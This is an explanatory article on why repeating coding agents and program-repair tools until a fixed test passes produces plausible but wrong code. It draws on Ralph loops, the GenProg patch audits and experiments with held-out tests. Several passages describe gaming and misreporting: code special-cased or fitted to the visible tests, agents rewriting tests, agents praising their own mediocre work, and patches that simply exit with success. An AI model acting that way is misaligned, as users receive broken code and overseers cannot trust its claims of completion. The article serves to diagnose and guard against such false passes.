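# Why repeating a coding agent until a fixed check passes yields plausible but wrong solutions

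## How the loop works and what a passing check leaves open

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. Many developers now run such agents in a loop. The agent writes code and a set of tests runs on it. If any test fails, the agent revises the code and the tests run again, until they all pass. This kind of loop is older than language models that write code. By 2009, researchers in automated program repair had similar tools, including GenProg, which edited buggy programs and re-ran their tests until none failed.

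These loops often end in code that passes every test and still does the wrong thing. This can happen even when nobody makes an obvious mistake and the agent isn't dishonest, though dishonesty can also cause it.

### The parts of the loop

The loop starts with a task, usually a written prompt or a file of specifications. The agent (in older tools, a search program) produces a candidate, a complete version of the code. The *completion check*, a fixed test or set of tests, then runs on the candidate. If the candidate fails, the agent receives some of the result as feedback and revises the code, and the check runs again. A stopping rule ends the loop when the check passes or the budget of rounds runs out.

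An agent learns little from a bare "fail", but an ordinary test report lists the input, the expected output and the actual output. An agent that reads "expected 2, got 1" has the right answer for that input and can write it straight into the program. In most loops, the completion check consists of *visible tests*, which are tests the agent can read or run while it works.

The best-known loop of this kind is "Ralph", which takes its name from Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. The software developer Geoffrey Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, published the technique in July 2025. In the current version of the post it is one line for the command shell:

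`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The first part means "repeat forever". Each pass sends the same file of instructions to Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When the agent exits, the next pass starts a new one with an empty memory. Only what is on disk carries over, which includes the code, the plan and any notes. Huntley asks for one task per pass and uses tests, type checkers or security scanners as "backpressure", by which he means anything that rejects bad code before the agent builds on it. But the line contains no stopping rule. Huntley watches the output, throws away the to-do list when it goes wrong, and sometimes wakes up to a codebase that does not compile.

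Later versions of the loop added stopping conditions. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent picks an unfinished task from a list, implements it, runs the tests, commits the code if they pass, marks the task as done and starts afresh on the next. Anthropic released a packaged version of Ralph in December 2025, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026). In Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, the user supplies a prompt, a completion phrase such as "DONE" and a maximum number of iterations. Whenever Claude tries to finish, a script called a stop hook blocks the exit and feeds in the same prompt again, until Claude has written the phrase or the limit is reached. Dex was disappointed because the plugin keeps everything in one session, and Dex saw the point of the original as handing small pieces of work to agents with fresh memories.

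### Who decides that the work is done

A larger difference between the packaged Ralph and a loop that ends on a test is that the plugin's stop hook does not examine the code. The hook searches the agent's transcript for the completion phrase, according to osisdie's analysis of the 191-line script in *深入解析 Claude Code 的 Ralph Loop Stop Hook*. The agent may well have run the tests before it wrote "DONE", but the loop does not ensure that it did. It relies on the plugin's instruction, quoted in the forum post *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, which forbids a false completion statement even if the agent believes that it is stuck or that the task is impossible.

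Relying on the agent's own verdict is risky. In a March 2026 post on long-running agents, an engineer at Anthropic reported that agents asked to evaluate their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a human would find it plainly mediocre. Having a second model judge the work eventually helped, but in early runs that model found real problems, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work.

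Claude Code's `/goal` command provides a stronger check than the agent's own claim that it has finished, but a weaker one than running a test directly. The user writes a condition, and after each turn a small separate model evaluates whether it holds. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, this model runs no commands and opens no files, so its evaluation relies on what is already in the conversation. A condition such as "all tests pass" works because the agent runs the tests and the result appears in the transcript. For a firmer rule, the same page points to a stop hook with the user's own script, which can run deterministic checks. OpenAI also has a `/goal` command, which its *Follow a goal* recommends for work with a "verifiable stopping condition".

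Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) recommends deterministic criteria, such as the number of tests passed, so that the agent doesn't have to decide what is "good enough". The result then depends on the quality of the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 agents in a Ralph-style loop for two weeks to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), he concluded that the verifier has to be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem." He put much of his effort into watching for the agents' mistakes and designing new tests to catch them, so the check kept changing during the project.

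The agent may also be able to change the check, which is worse. Huntley has the agent write tests along with the code, and leaves notes to help later passes decide whether to delete, modify or fix a failing test. Anthropic suggests adding a constraint to the goal, such as that no other test file may change. False results also occur in the strict case, where the tests are external and the agent cannot change them, which is the simplest case to reason about.

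### Why passing is not the same as being right

Program repair researchers encountered this problem first and supplied most of the vocabulary. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) distinguished plausible solutions from correct ones, which earlier evaluations had conflated. A *plausible solution* is code that passes the completion check, whether or not it is right. A *correct solution* does what the specification or the user intended, including on untested inputs. Code that is plausible but not correct is a *false pass*. *ComPass* (2026) draws the same distinction, using the developer's own fix as the standard of correctness.

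A program can pass its tests and still be wrong because each test checks the output for only one input. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes test suites as input-output specifications that are typically inadequate to define all of a program's intended behaviour. A function that takes three 32-bit integers has 2^96 possible inputs, about 8 × 10^28, and four tests check four of them. A program could pass any finite set of tests by looking up the tested inputs in a table and returning zero for everything else. Passing tests therefore can't identify the correct program without something more, such as the specification the agent has read or its habit of writing general code.

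Real cases look less artificial than a lookup table. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) describes a program that runs past the end of a buffer, a fault that one of three tests triggers. A repair tool adds a condition that keeps the index below 3, and all three tests pass, but the program is still buggy. Carlini met a similar problem on a much larger scale. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

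*Test adequacy* is how well a set of tests separates correct programs from wrong ones. It depends on which wrong programs the tests reject, not just on how many tests there are.

The specification may also be wrong. About a month into building a programming language with Ralph, Huntley noticed that the specification defined one keyword twice, for opposing purposes. Better tests of that specification would only have enforced the mistake.

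### A worked example: the median of three numbers

Repair researchers have long used a small exercise to show the problem, and it appears in 2015 slides by Stolee, Le Goues and Brun: write a function that takes three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and returns the median, the one in the middle by size. Suppose the completion check has three tests, (1,2,3), (3,2,1) and (5,7,9), with expected answers 2, 2 and 7. This program passes:

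```
def median(a, b, c):
    return b
```

In every test, the middle value is also the second number, so a program that just returns the second number would pass. The tests do rule out some wrong programs. Without (5,7,9), a program that always returned 2 would have passed as well.

Now someone adds the test (2,1,3), with expected answer 2. The program returns 1 and fails, and the loop starts up again. One possible repair puts a special case in front:

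```
    if (a, b, c) == (2, 1, 3):
        return 2
    return b
```

Another adds a branch that looks more like reasoning about medians:

```
    if b < a and a < c:
        return a
    return b
```

Both pass all four tests and both are wrong, as the lower half of this table shows.

| Input | Median | Return *b* | Special case | Extra branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3), visible | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
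| (3,2,1), visible | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (5,7,9), visible | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (2,1,3), visible | 2 | 1, wrong | 2 | 2 |
| (5,4,6), held out | 5 | 4, wrong | 4, wrong | 5 |
| (1,3,2), held out | 2 | 3, wrong | 3, wrong | 3, wrong |
| (2,3,1), held out | 2 | 3, wrong | 3, wrong | 3, wrong |
| (3,1,2), held out | 2 | 1, wrong | 1, wrong | 1, wrong |

The special case handles only one input, while the extra branch handles every input where *b* < *a* < *c*, which makes the code correct for three of the six possible orderings of three different numbers. Both are examples of *overfitting*, which means fitting code to the particular tests used, so that it fails on other tests of the same specification. The term does not imply intent. The extra branch overfits less severely than the special case, but a check that reports only "all tests passed" cannot show the difference.

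Six tests, one for each ordering, would be enough if the program only compared its three inputs with one another and returned one of them, at least when the numbers differ, because its behaviour would then depend only on the ordering. The special case breaks that assumption by comparing the inputs with fixed numbers, so an agent could pass all six tests by writing six special cases.

The lower rows of the table are *held-out tests*, which check the same specification but are used only to judge the solution. Smith, Barr and colleagues explained in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) that if the tests that guided a repair also grade it, the grade cannot distinguish a correct patch from an overfitted one. The usual measure of overfitting is the *held-out gap*, the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. The gap is 100 percentage points for the special case,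 which passes all four visible tests and none of the four held-out tests, and 75 for the extra branch.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, apply the same measure to large programming tasks. For a SQL database, for example, their visible tests exercise joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while the held-out tests combine these features in a single query, as the specification requires. They call the difference the "reward hacking gap". A gap of zero is weaker evidence that no hacking is happening than they take it to be. If the held-out tests for the median had been (4,6,8) and (9,5,1), both wrong repairs would have passed them and the gap would have been zero. A large gap is better evidence because it shows that something is wrong with the code, but it does not show how the code came to be that way.

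### Three routes to a false pass

The median program can go wrong through luck, through fitting or through deliberate exploitation.

"Return *b*" was wrong but passed the first three tests by luck, without any feedback having shaped it. A loop that generates many candidates has many chances to produce such a program.

Fitting begins when the agent receives the result of a failed test. From the failure on (2,1,3), the agent learns which input to handle and what to return, and either repair is a natural response. An agent could write the extra branch believing that it had found the missing case. With more rounds of feedback, it may reach the correct program, or it may keep adding branches that cover the visible tests and little else.

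In deliberate exploitation, the agent knows that the special case does not compute a median but writes it anyway to end the loop. It might also rewrite the test, if it has access. Researchers use *specification gaming* to mean satisfying a check as written without achieving its purpose, and *reward hacking* when the check serves as a reward. Many authors use both terms regardless of what the system knew. Zhao and colleagues count as reward hacking both programs that memorise the test inputs and programs whose features each work alone but fail to share data. Memorising the inputs may well be cheating, but the failure to share data could easily be poor engineering.

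The finished code often doesn't show which route led to a false pass. A blind search, a careless repair and a deliberate cheat can all produce the same two lines for (2,1,3), so evidence about one route doesn't automatically apply to another. GenProg had no representation of what a median is, so its false passes can only have come from luck or fitting. Calculations about repeated attempts deal with luck and assume nothing about what the agent learns from a failure. Held-out tests can catch a false pass from any route, but they don't identify the route. To establish deliberate exploitation, an experiment also has to show that the agent understood what the user wanted and took the shortcut anyway.

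## What audits of GenProg's patches found

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico built GenProg to repair bugs in C programs, and in 2012 they reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in large open-source projects. Three years later, researchers at MIT examined the patches and found correct patches for only two of the 105 defects.

### How GenProg searches for a patch

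GenProg starts from a buggy program and two groups of tests. The program passes the first group, which represents behaviour that a repair must keep. It fails the second group, often a single test, which exposes the bug. *GenProg* (2012), by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, gives the example of nullhttpd, a small web server. An attacker could overflow its memory with a POST request (the kind a browser sends when someone submits a form) that gave a negative number as its length.

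The search runs as follows, with the settings that Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), used for the 105 defects:

1. GenProg runs the tests and records which statements each one executes, a step known as fault localisation. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1.0, a statement that both groups execute gets 0.1, and a statement that no test executes gets 0. The weight sets the chance of an edit there.
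2. It creates 40 candidate patches by making random edits at the weighted places. An edit deletes the statement, inserts another statement before it or replaces it, with equal probability. Anything GenProg inserts is a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It scores each candidate by the tests it passes. To save time, it first uses the failing tests and a random tenth of the others, and runs the whole suite only on candidates with a perfect score on that sample.
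4. It selects high scorers as parents and recombines them in pairs. A child gets the edits of both parents, minus each edit that a coin toss removes. Parents and children then receive one more random edit each and form the next generation.
5. It stops at the first candidate that passes every test, or gives up after ten generations or 12 hours.

The score, or fitness, is a weighted count:

fitness = *W*₁ × (originally passing tests that still pass) + *W*₂ × (originally failing tests that now pass)

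In the study of 105 defects, *W*₁ was 1 and *W*₂ was 2.

GenProg copies existing code on the assumption that a programmer who forgets a check in one place has probably written it correctly in another. This was true of nullhttpd, where a different function did check the length. Once a patch passes the tests, GenProg can also shrink it by removing every edit that the tests don't need. This makes the patch easier to read, but it also removes any edit that matters only on untested inputs.

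### Why one failing test gives little guidance

An evolutionary search makes progress when a partly right candidate scores better than a wrong one. Suppose a program passes 49 of its 50 tests. A full repair scores higher, but a patch that does half of what the repair requires still fails the last test, so it scores the same as an irrelevant edit. Qi and colleagues point out that most of the 105 defects had only one failing test, and that a genetic search then easily turns into a random one. A later tool, RSRepair, kept GenProg's machinery but replaced the genetic search with random search, and its developers reported that it found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

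The little guidance that remains can mislead the search. In the same example, a patch that passes the failing test but breaks one of the others scores 50, more than the original program. In their earlier experiments, Le Goues and colleagues gave the failing test a weight of 10 and used only about two to six passing tests per program. A candidate that passed the failing test could therefore outscore the original even if it broke all the others. It would not end the search, but it would be favoured as a parent for the next generation.

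Fault localisation adds to the problem by directing most edits to code that the failing test executes and the passing tests do not. GenProg can remove this code without breaking a passing test. Deletion is also the easiest edit to get right by chance, because the search only has to find the right place, while for an insertion it also has to pick a suitable statement to copy.

When Le Goues and colleagues left out the test of ordinary POST requests, GenProg repaired nullhttpd by disabling POST requests entirely, which they called the most expedient way to pass all the tests. They considered this reasonable as a quick fix for a security hole. When they included the POST test, GenProg found a repair that kept POST requests working.

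### From 55 repairs to two

The 105 defects came from eight C programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. The programs included the PHP and Python interpreters and libtiff, a library for image files. Le Goues and colleagues calculated that each successful repair cost $7.32 in rented computing time. They closely compared two of GenProg's repairs with the developers' own but had not read all 318 distinct patches. They wrote that developers would have to inspect and validate its patches.

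Qi and colleagues downloaded the patches, applied them, recompiled the programs and compared the output on each test input with the correct output. Of 414 GenProg patches, 304 gave a wrong result on at least one input in the test suite that was supposed to have validated them. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave correct output on every input. These patches had passed the completion check as GenProg ran it, but the check did not test what people assumed it did. Qi and colleagues call a patch "plausible" only if its output is correct on all the test inputs, and the counts below follow their usage.

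The fault lay in what Qi and colleagues call *weak proxies*, tests that look for a sign of success without comparing the output with the right answer. When a program ends, it gives the operating system a number called an exit code, and 0 conventionally means that nothing went wrong. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only for exit code 0, so a patched image tool could write a ruined image, or none, and still pass those tests. Qi and colleagues believe the libtiff developers wrote these scripts to test code by human programmers.

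PHP had a stranger problem. Its test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's test harness ran that script on the freshly patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behaviour of the script that was judging it. The harness also read only part of the exit status, with the result that a test script that crashed could count as a success. In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues (2015) showed one PHP patch that the harness had accepted, which amounts to this:

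`main(){ exit(0); }`

An interpreter with this patch exits immediately and reports success without running any PHP. GenProg had reportedly repaired 28 PHP defects, but only five of them had a plausible patch.

That left 18 defects with at least one plausible patch. Qi and colleagues examined each of these patches in context and judged that GenProg had correct patches for two of the defects. They applied the same procedure to RSRepair and to AE, a relative of GenProg that considers every single edit and skips those it can recognise as equivalent. For RSRepair, they took the first five patches for each defect.

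| Tool | Defects tried | Reported repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

The count fell from 55 to two because of two separate failures, which call for different remedies. 37 of the defects had no plausible patch, and better test scripts would have exposed this, since the tests already included the inputs and the right answers. The patches for the other 16 are false passes in the stricter sense, because they produced the right output on every test but were still wrong.

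### Deletion as the easiest way to pass

Many of the patches looked complicated, but nearly all of them had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or adding one early return or exit (last column of the table). This accounts for most of those false passes. Qi and colleagues describe a common pattern in which one test exposes a fault in a feature and no other test uses that feature, so a patch that removes the feature passes every test.

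One libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The test suite included an input that wrongly triggered the check, but none that should have triggered it. The patches removed the check. This brought back a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff, which could let a remote attacker run their own code. The patches for gzip, a compression program, left it unable to decompress non-zero files.

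In a longer version of the audit, Qi and colleagues also examined 11 patches for the small programs in the first GenProg papers, from 2009, and found nine to be wrong. One of the wrong patches was for `look`, which searches a sorted file for lines beginning with a given string. The patch made the program exit immediately without printing anything. The correct output for every test happened to be empty, so the patch was plausible even by the strict definition.

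GenProg's developers did test the quality of the patches. Le Goues and colleagues sent 100,000 randomly generated requests to each of three repaired systems and found no new failures. The repairs also stopped ten variants of each original attack, and the team concluded that the patches did not just block the exact original attacks. That conclusion is compatible with the audit, since a program that has lost a feature is also safe from attacks on that feature. The team knew that one of the three repairs, to PHP, had disabled the replacement of single characters in text. Even a large sample of ordinary use can miss such a loss. When they replayed a day of real traffic to a university room-booking system written in PHP, the number of successful requests hardly changed, because much of the affected code ran rarely or had nothing to replace.

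Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality, to test how much of GenProg's performance came from deletion. Kali forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts an early return, or removes a statement. It ranks statements by how many failing tests execute them, then by how few passing tests do, and works through the top 500 in a fixed order. It uses no population, recombination or copying, and considers fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per defect. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for three, matching AE and beating GenProg. It also searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed a developer to name the file to repair.

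In Kali's three successes, removing code happened to be the right fix. Kali is useful as a control, though Qi and colleagues do not recommend it as a repair tool. If a program that only removes code can pass the suite, a pass by a more sophisticated tool is weak evidence that it has repaired anything. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, used a new version of Kali in this way on 224 Java bugs, to identify those whose tests were too weak to specify the behaviour. They also ran GenProg and a third tool, Nopol, on the same bugs. Of the 42 plausible patches they examined by hand, they considered only eight undoubtedly correct.

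### What better tests changed

Qi and colleagues repaired the scripts and added a test to expose each plausible but wrong patch. They then reran GenProg, with the same random seeds, wherever it had produced a wrong patch. The first rerun produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. Both defects were among the 18 that already had plausible patches, so repairing the scripts had not led to a patch for any of the other 37. Qi and colleagues then added one more test for each of the two defects, and a second rerun produced no patches.

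One possible explanation is that GenProg's edits could not express a correct repair. SPR, a tool that two of the auditors had developed, could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's edits could have produced only three of those patches. GenProg is severely restricted by having to copy existing code. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers, in which only 3 to 17 per cent could have been assembled from lines already in the program.

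The other explanation is that correct patches were available but the search was too weak to find them because it had no gradient to follow. This probably hurt GenProg's results somewhat. AE found a correct patch for a fault in how PHP reads web addresses by copying an existing `if` statement to a new place, a kind of edit GenProg also makes. But if GenProg's edits could produce only about three correct patches and it had already found two, a better search over the same edits would have found only about one more. The first explanation seems to account for most of the result.

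Stronger test suites didn't get correct patches out of GenProg in the rerun, which Qi and colleagues summarise by saying that such suites don't help. They did help for deciding whether to accept a patch, because GenProg returned no patch instead of a wrong one. The result also depends on GenProg's limits. A tool that can write a correct repair may find it once the tests reject the wrong ones, so the rerun is poor evidence about what stronger tests would do for a modern coding agent.

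### Objections, replies and later tools

By the auditors' count, 36 of the 105 defects were deliberate changes in functionality rather than bugs. Le Goues and colleagues had collected the defects by searching each project's history for a version that passed tests an earlier version failed, a method that picks up both. GenProg can only delete and copy code, so it has little hope of adding a new feature, and its 2 correct patches out of 105 make it look somewhat worse at fixing bugs than it was. Qi and colleagues note that one of those two patches also made a deliberate change in functionality. It removed Python's support for two-digit years, which had worked properly until the developers decided to drop it. The other patch deleted an obsolete check in PHP.

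Two of the auditors, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, were developing competing repair tools. However, the auditors published a failing test for every patch they called wrong, so others could check the verdicts, and the program developers' own versions pass the new tests. A more serious limit is that the findings come from only eight programs and their test suites. Qi and colleagues say deletion should work less well where the tests cover the faulty feature more thoroughly.

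A wrong patch can still be useful to a person. Of Kali's 24 plausible but wrong patches, 13 changed the same line that the developers later changed, so they pointed to the right place. Some wrong patches also keep a program running. For example, the web server lighttpd refused to start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the patches removed the check that stopped it. These benefits depend on somebody reading the patch before using it, and a loop that stops as soon as a patch passes skips that step.

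The GenProg team seems to have accepted much of the criticism. Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, commented on a draft of the audit. On the website for its bug collection, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, the team now warns that some of the test suites, including libtiff's, are "inadequate for making strong claims about correctness". Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) gave a talk titled *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean* at a session honouring the first GenProg paper as the most influential of its conference ten years earlier.

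Later tools did better on the same defects by using information that the tests do not contain. Long and Rinard's Prophet learns from a large collection of past human patches what successful ones tend to look like, and tries the candidates that resemble them first. Qi and colleagues credit it with correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, 12 more than GenProg. Their slides instead list 15 correct out of 42 defects with plausible patches. On either count, roughly two thirds of the defects with plausible patches had no correct one.

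## Experiments that varied the tests given to repair tools

The researchers who audited GenProg's patches worked mostly with the tests that each project already had. They could show that wrong patches had passed those tests, but not how the patches would have changed with fewer tests or tests from another source. In the same year, Smith and colleagues ran two repair tools on the same buggy programs with different sets of tests, then judged each patch by held-out tests.

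### Two test suites for each program

The experiment needed many buggy programs with two good test suites each. Real projects rarely have these, so the team used homework from an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis. About 200 students had written six short programs, such as one that finds the median of three numbers and one that counts syllables. The instructor's solutions are 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and their saved submissions contained 998 different buggy versions, which the team published as the IntroClass dataset.

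The instructor had written one test suite from the text of each assignment, by dividing the possible inputs into kinds and picking one of each. The researchers made the second suite with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's code to find inputs that reach its different branches. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand until every branch had run. Each suite has only six to ten tests.

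The main experiment used the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The tools were GenProg and RSRepair, a related tool that searches at random and makes only one edit per patch. Each tool received either all the instructor's tests or a random 75, 50 or 25 per cent of them, sampled to keep about the same ratio of passing to failing tests. Each tool ran with 20 random seeds for each version and test-suite size, for a total of 62,240 runs per tool. The generated suite was used as the held-out tests.

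Each repair tool received randomly chosen tests, while the buggy program, the tool and the held-out tests stayed the same. This design is therefore better than an audit of finished patches at showing that the tests caused a difference in the patches. However, only runs that produced a patch have a score, and a smaller suite may let the tool patch programs it would otherwise have failed to patch, so the scores for smaller and larger suites may cover different programs.

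### How the patches did on held-out tests

A beginner could write each of the programs in about 20 lines. GenProg found a patch for 59.9 per cent of them and RSRepair for 57.1 per cent. Every patch passed all its visible tests. The median GenProg patch passed 75 per cent of the held-out tests, a held-out gap of 25 percentage points, and the mean was 68.7 per cent. RSRepair had the same median and a mean of 72.1 per cent.

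Larger visible suites reduced overfitting for both tools. The trend was statistically significant, but suite size explained little of the variation between patches.

Some patches left the program worse than before. RSRepair's patches were more likely to do this when the program had passed more tests at the start. For GenProg, Smith and colleagues give conflicting accounts. In their abstract, they describe the tools as equally likely to break and to fix tests in programs that already pass most of them, but in their results section they describe more breaking than fixing. GenProg's trend line for these programs is slightly above zero, so its patches probably fixed about as many tests as they broke. Some of the pattern is arithmetic, since a program that already passes nearly every held-out test can gain only a few more passes but can lose many.

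The team also tried two remedies. GenProg's developers had suggested that shrinking a patch to its necessary edits would reduce overfitting, but the shrunken patches did no better on held-out tests than the originals. The second remedy was voting, in which the team ran all the patched versions of a program on each input and took the most common output, provided the 20 runs had produced at least three patches. Voting brought a negligible improvement, and only for RSRepair when the generated suite had guided the repair. It works if each version makes different mistakes, but these patches were too alike.

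### Instructor-written and generated tests

The largest effect came from swapping the two suites, so that the generated tests were used to guide the repair and the instructor's tests to evaluate it. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, a 2020 follow-up by Motwani, Soto and colleagues, reports that repairs passed about 80 per cent of held-out tests when guided by the instructor's tests, and about 50 per cent when guided by the generated tests.

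One student's median program shows how this can happen. It failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, as in (8,2,6). Using the generated suite, GenProg changed the program to return the third number whenever the first was larger than the second. The patched program passes all six generated tests and gets (8,2,6) right, but it now returns 8 for (6,2,8) and 2 for (8,6,2), when both medians are 6. It passes five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six before the patch.

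The generated suite runs every branch of the instructor's solution, but none of its tests has a first number strictly between the other two, and half of them contain repeated numbers. The instructor's suite covers all six orderings of three different numbers, and the patch would have failed it. Branch coverage of a correct program is therefore a poor guide to whether a test suite is adequate.

The result also depended on the random seed. With the same generated tests but a different seed, GenProg instead added a final line that returns the third number when no earlier condition applies. Smith and colleagues call this a reasonable solution but regard the student's checks for equal numbers as a remaining error. Those checks are right, because if two of three numbers are equal, that value is the median. The second patch is correct for every input, but the first passed the same completion check.

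The comparison between test suites is weaker evidence than the comparison between suite sizes, because swapping the suites changed both the tests that guided the repair and the tests used to evaluate the patches. A suite that rejects more wrong programs guides repair better and also makes the evaluation stricter. Motwani and colleagues add that the two halves of the comparison used different sets of buggy programs.

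### Students who knew the task

The students' own fixes also often failed the held-out tests, even though the students had read the assignment, so a repair tool's lack of information about the task may not fully explain its overfitting. The difference between students and tools was not statistically significant, although the students' results varied much more.

Smith and colleagues describe this as overfitting by novices. The students could hardly have fitted their programs to particular inputs, because they never saw the tests and learned only how many had run and how many had passed after each submission. Most of their failures were probably ordinary mistakes that the instructor's tests happened to miss. Understanding the task evidently doesn't guarantee a correct program when work stops at a passing check. However, the students are the experiment's only evidence about programmers that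 can read the specification, and beginners are a poor stand-in for a modern coding agent.

### A stronger search on the same programs

GenProg and RSRepair have little code to copy in a 20-line program. In *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with tools that construct new expressions. The main one, Angelix, replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown and works out which values would make the tests pass. A constraint solver then builds an expression that produces those values and stays close to the original code.

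Angelix also overfitted, because even a search that is better at satisfying the tests has no other criterion for choosing a patch. Of its 81 patches for IntroClass programs, 61 (75 per cent) failed at least one held-out test. Three other solver-based methods did worse.

For another faulty median program, Angelix first inferred its requirements from the input (6,2,8) alone and produced a wrong patch. When the visible suite also included (8,2,6), which that patch got wrong, Angelix produced a correct patch.

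Le and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the size of the visible suite made little difference, though their counts suggest some effect. The share of Angelix patches that overfitted fell from 84 per cent with a quarter of the tests to 75 per cent with all of them. On a second dataset, from a programming contest, it fell from 88 to 54 per cent, although the figures for the full suites come from a separate set of runs. Where the tests came from mattered less consistently than in the earlier experiment. Angelix did about equally well with either suite, but for two of the other methods the share of overfitting patches rose from about 80 to 95 per cent with the generated tests.

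### Real bugs in Java projects

Results from homework may not carry over to large programs. Motwani and colleagues therefore used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, and tried to repair 357 of them with four tools. Two were Java versions of GenProg and RSRepair. The third, Par, applies templates derived from human patches. The fourth, SimFix, adapts similar code from the same project, using kinds of changes programmers often make.

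The projects' own tests guided the repairs. The team generated the held-out tests by running EvoSuite, a test generator, on the version the developers had already corrected. They kept only the bugs for which these tests executed every statement in the methods the developers had changed, and at least 80 per cent of the surrounding classes. That left 71 bugs, with a median of 648 held-out tests per bug.

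| Tool | Bugs patched, of 357 | Patches that passed every held-out test | Bugs where the best patch improved the program | Bugs where the best patch made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 49 | 24.3% | 33% | 24% |
| RSRepair | 44 | 19.5% | 32% | 42% |
| Par | 38 | 13.8% | 20% | 40% |
| SimFix | 68 | 46.1% | 46% | 17% |

The average patch passed about 96 per cent of the held-out tests, compared with 68.7 per cent on student programs, but the buggy programs had passed 98.3 per cent before any repair. One bug in a large program affects few of the tests, so a patch can pass most of them and still do more harm than good. The last two columns of the table compare each program before and after the repair, using the best patch for each bug. Although this choice favours the tools, about two thirds of these patches failed to improve the program.

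SimFix did best, and like Prophet it draws on past human patches. Par also draws on them but did worst, so their use can't fully explain SimFix's result.

The team then varied the projects' test suites. Each reduced suite kept all the tests that exposed the bug and added a random selection of the others. Larger suites led to only very slightly better patches. One extra test raised the held-out pass rate by about 0.02 percentage points for GenProg and by 0.002 for SimFix. Higher coverage was associated with slightly worse patches for three of the tools. Motwani and colleagues take this to suggest that improving the test suites is unlikely to improve the patches.

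That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Most tests in a large project have nothing to do with a given bug, so adding tests at random is unlikely to rule out a wrong patch for it. The experiment did not include tests aimed at the faulty feature, like the input that corrected Angelix's median program. The average pass rate also had little room to rise. The result is good evidence against judging the adequacy of tests by their number, but it does little to show that better tests are useless.

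The advantage of human-written tests mostly held in a fairer comparison, limited to bugs that a tool could patch with either kind of suite. The developers' tests led to clearly better patches for GenProg and RSRepair, based on 12 bugs and 13 bugs respectively. Par had the opposite result, but on only two bugs. Voting again made no significant difference.

### The oracle problem

Writing targeted tests takes people's time, so it would help to generate them automatically. A generator can easily produce thousands of inputs, but each test also needs the right output, which the generator doesn't provide. This is called the *oracle problem*. An oracle is any source of the right output, whether a person, a document or another program.

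The experiments on IntroClass and Defects4J took the expected outputs for their tests from a program that was already correct, either the instructor's solution or the developers' fix. Someone who has such a program doesn't usually need a repair tool. The test generator also still has to find inputs that expose the bug. For 31 of 68 Java bugs, none of the tests that EvoSuite generated from the corrected version failed on the buggy one.

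Other oracles have their own faults. Where a second implementation of the same specification exists, as with web browsers, it may contain the same mistakes. Some tools extract expected behaviour from comments and documentation, which helps only if that behaviour is described there. The easiest oracle to obtain is the buggy program itself, but using it means assuming that most of what the program does is right.

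In *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, Zhongxing Yu and four colleagues tested this last option on 224 Defects4J bugs. They illustrate its weakness with a calculator whose `add` function works correctly unless the first number is 10, when it subtracts. If the generator picks the input (5,5), it records the answer 10, and the resulting test protects correct behaviour. If it picks (10,8), it records the wrong answer, 2, and any correct repair will fail the resulting test.

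A repair tool that accepted only patches passing every generated test would therefore reject some correct patches. Yu's team tried two ways to avoid this. With jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, they ran the search for two hours, collected all the plausible patches and picked the one that failed the fewest generated tests. With Nopol, which uses a solver to repair faulty conditions, they added the generated tests one at a time and dropped any test that stopped Nopol from finding a patch.

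The extra tests changed the chosen patch in 615 of 810 runs with jGenProg and in more than half of the 1,220 runs with Nopol. They rarely led to a correct patch where the original was wrong, and never did so for jGenProg. jGenProg's original patches were correct for five bugs, but with the generated tests, only 91 of 150 runs on those bugs produced a correct patch. For one bug, the wrong patch that replaced a correct one failed none of the generated tests. Choosing the patch that changes the program's behaviour least can favour one that leaves most of the bug in place.

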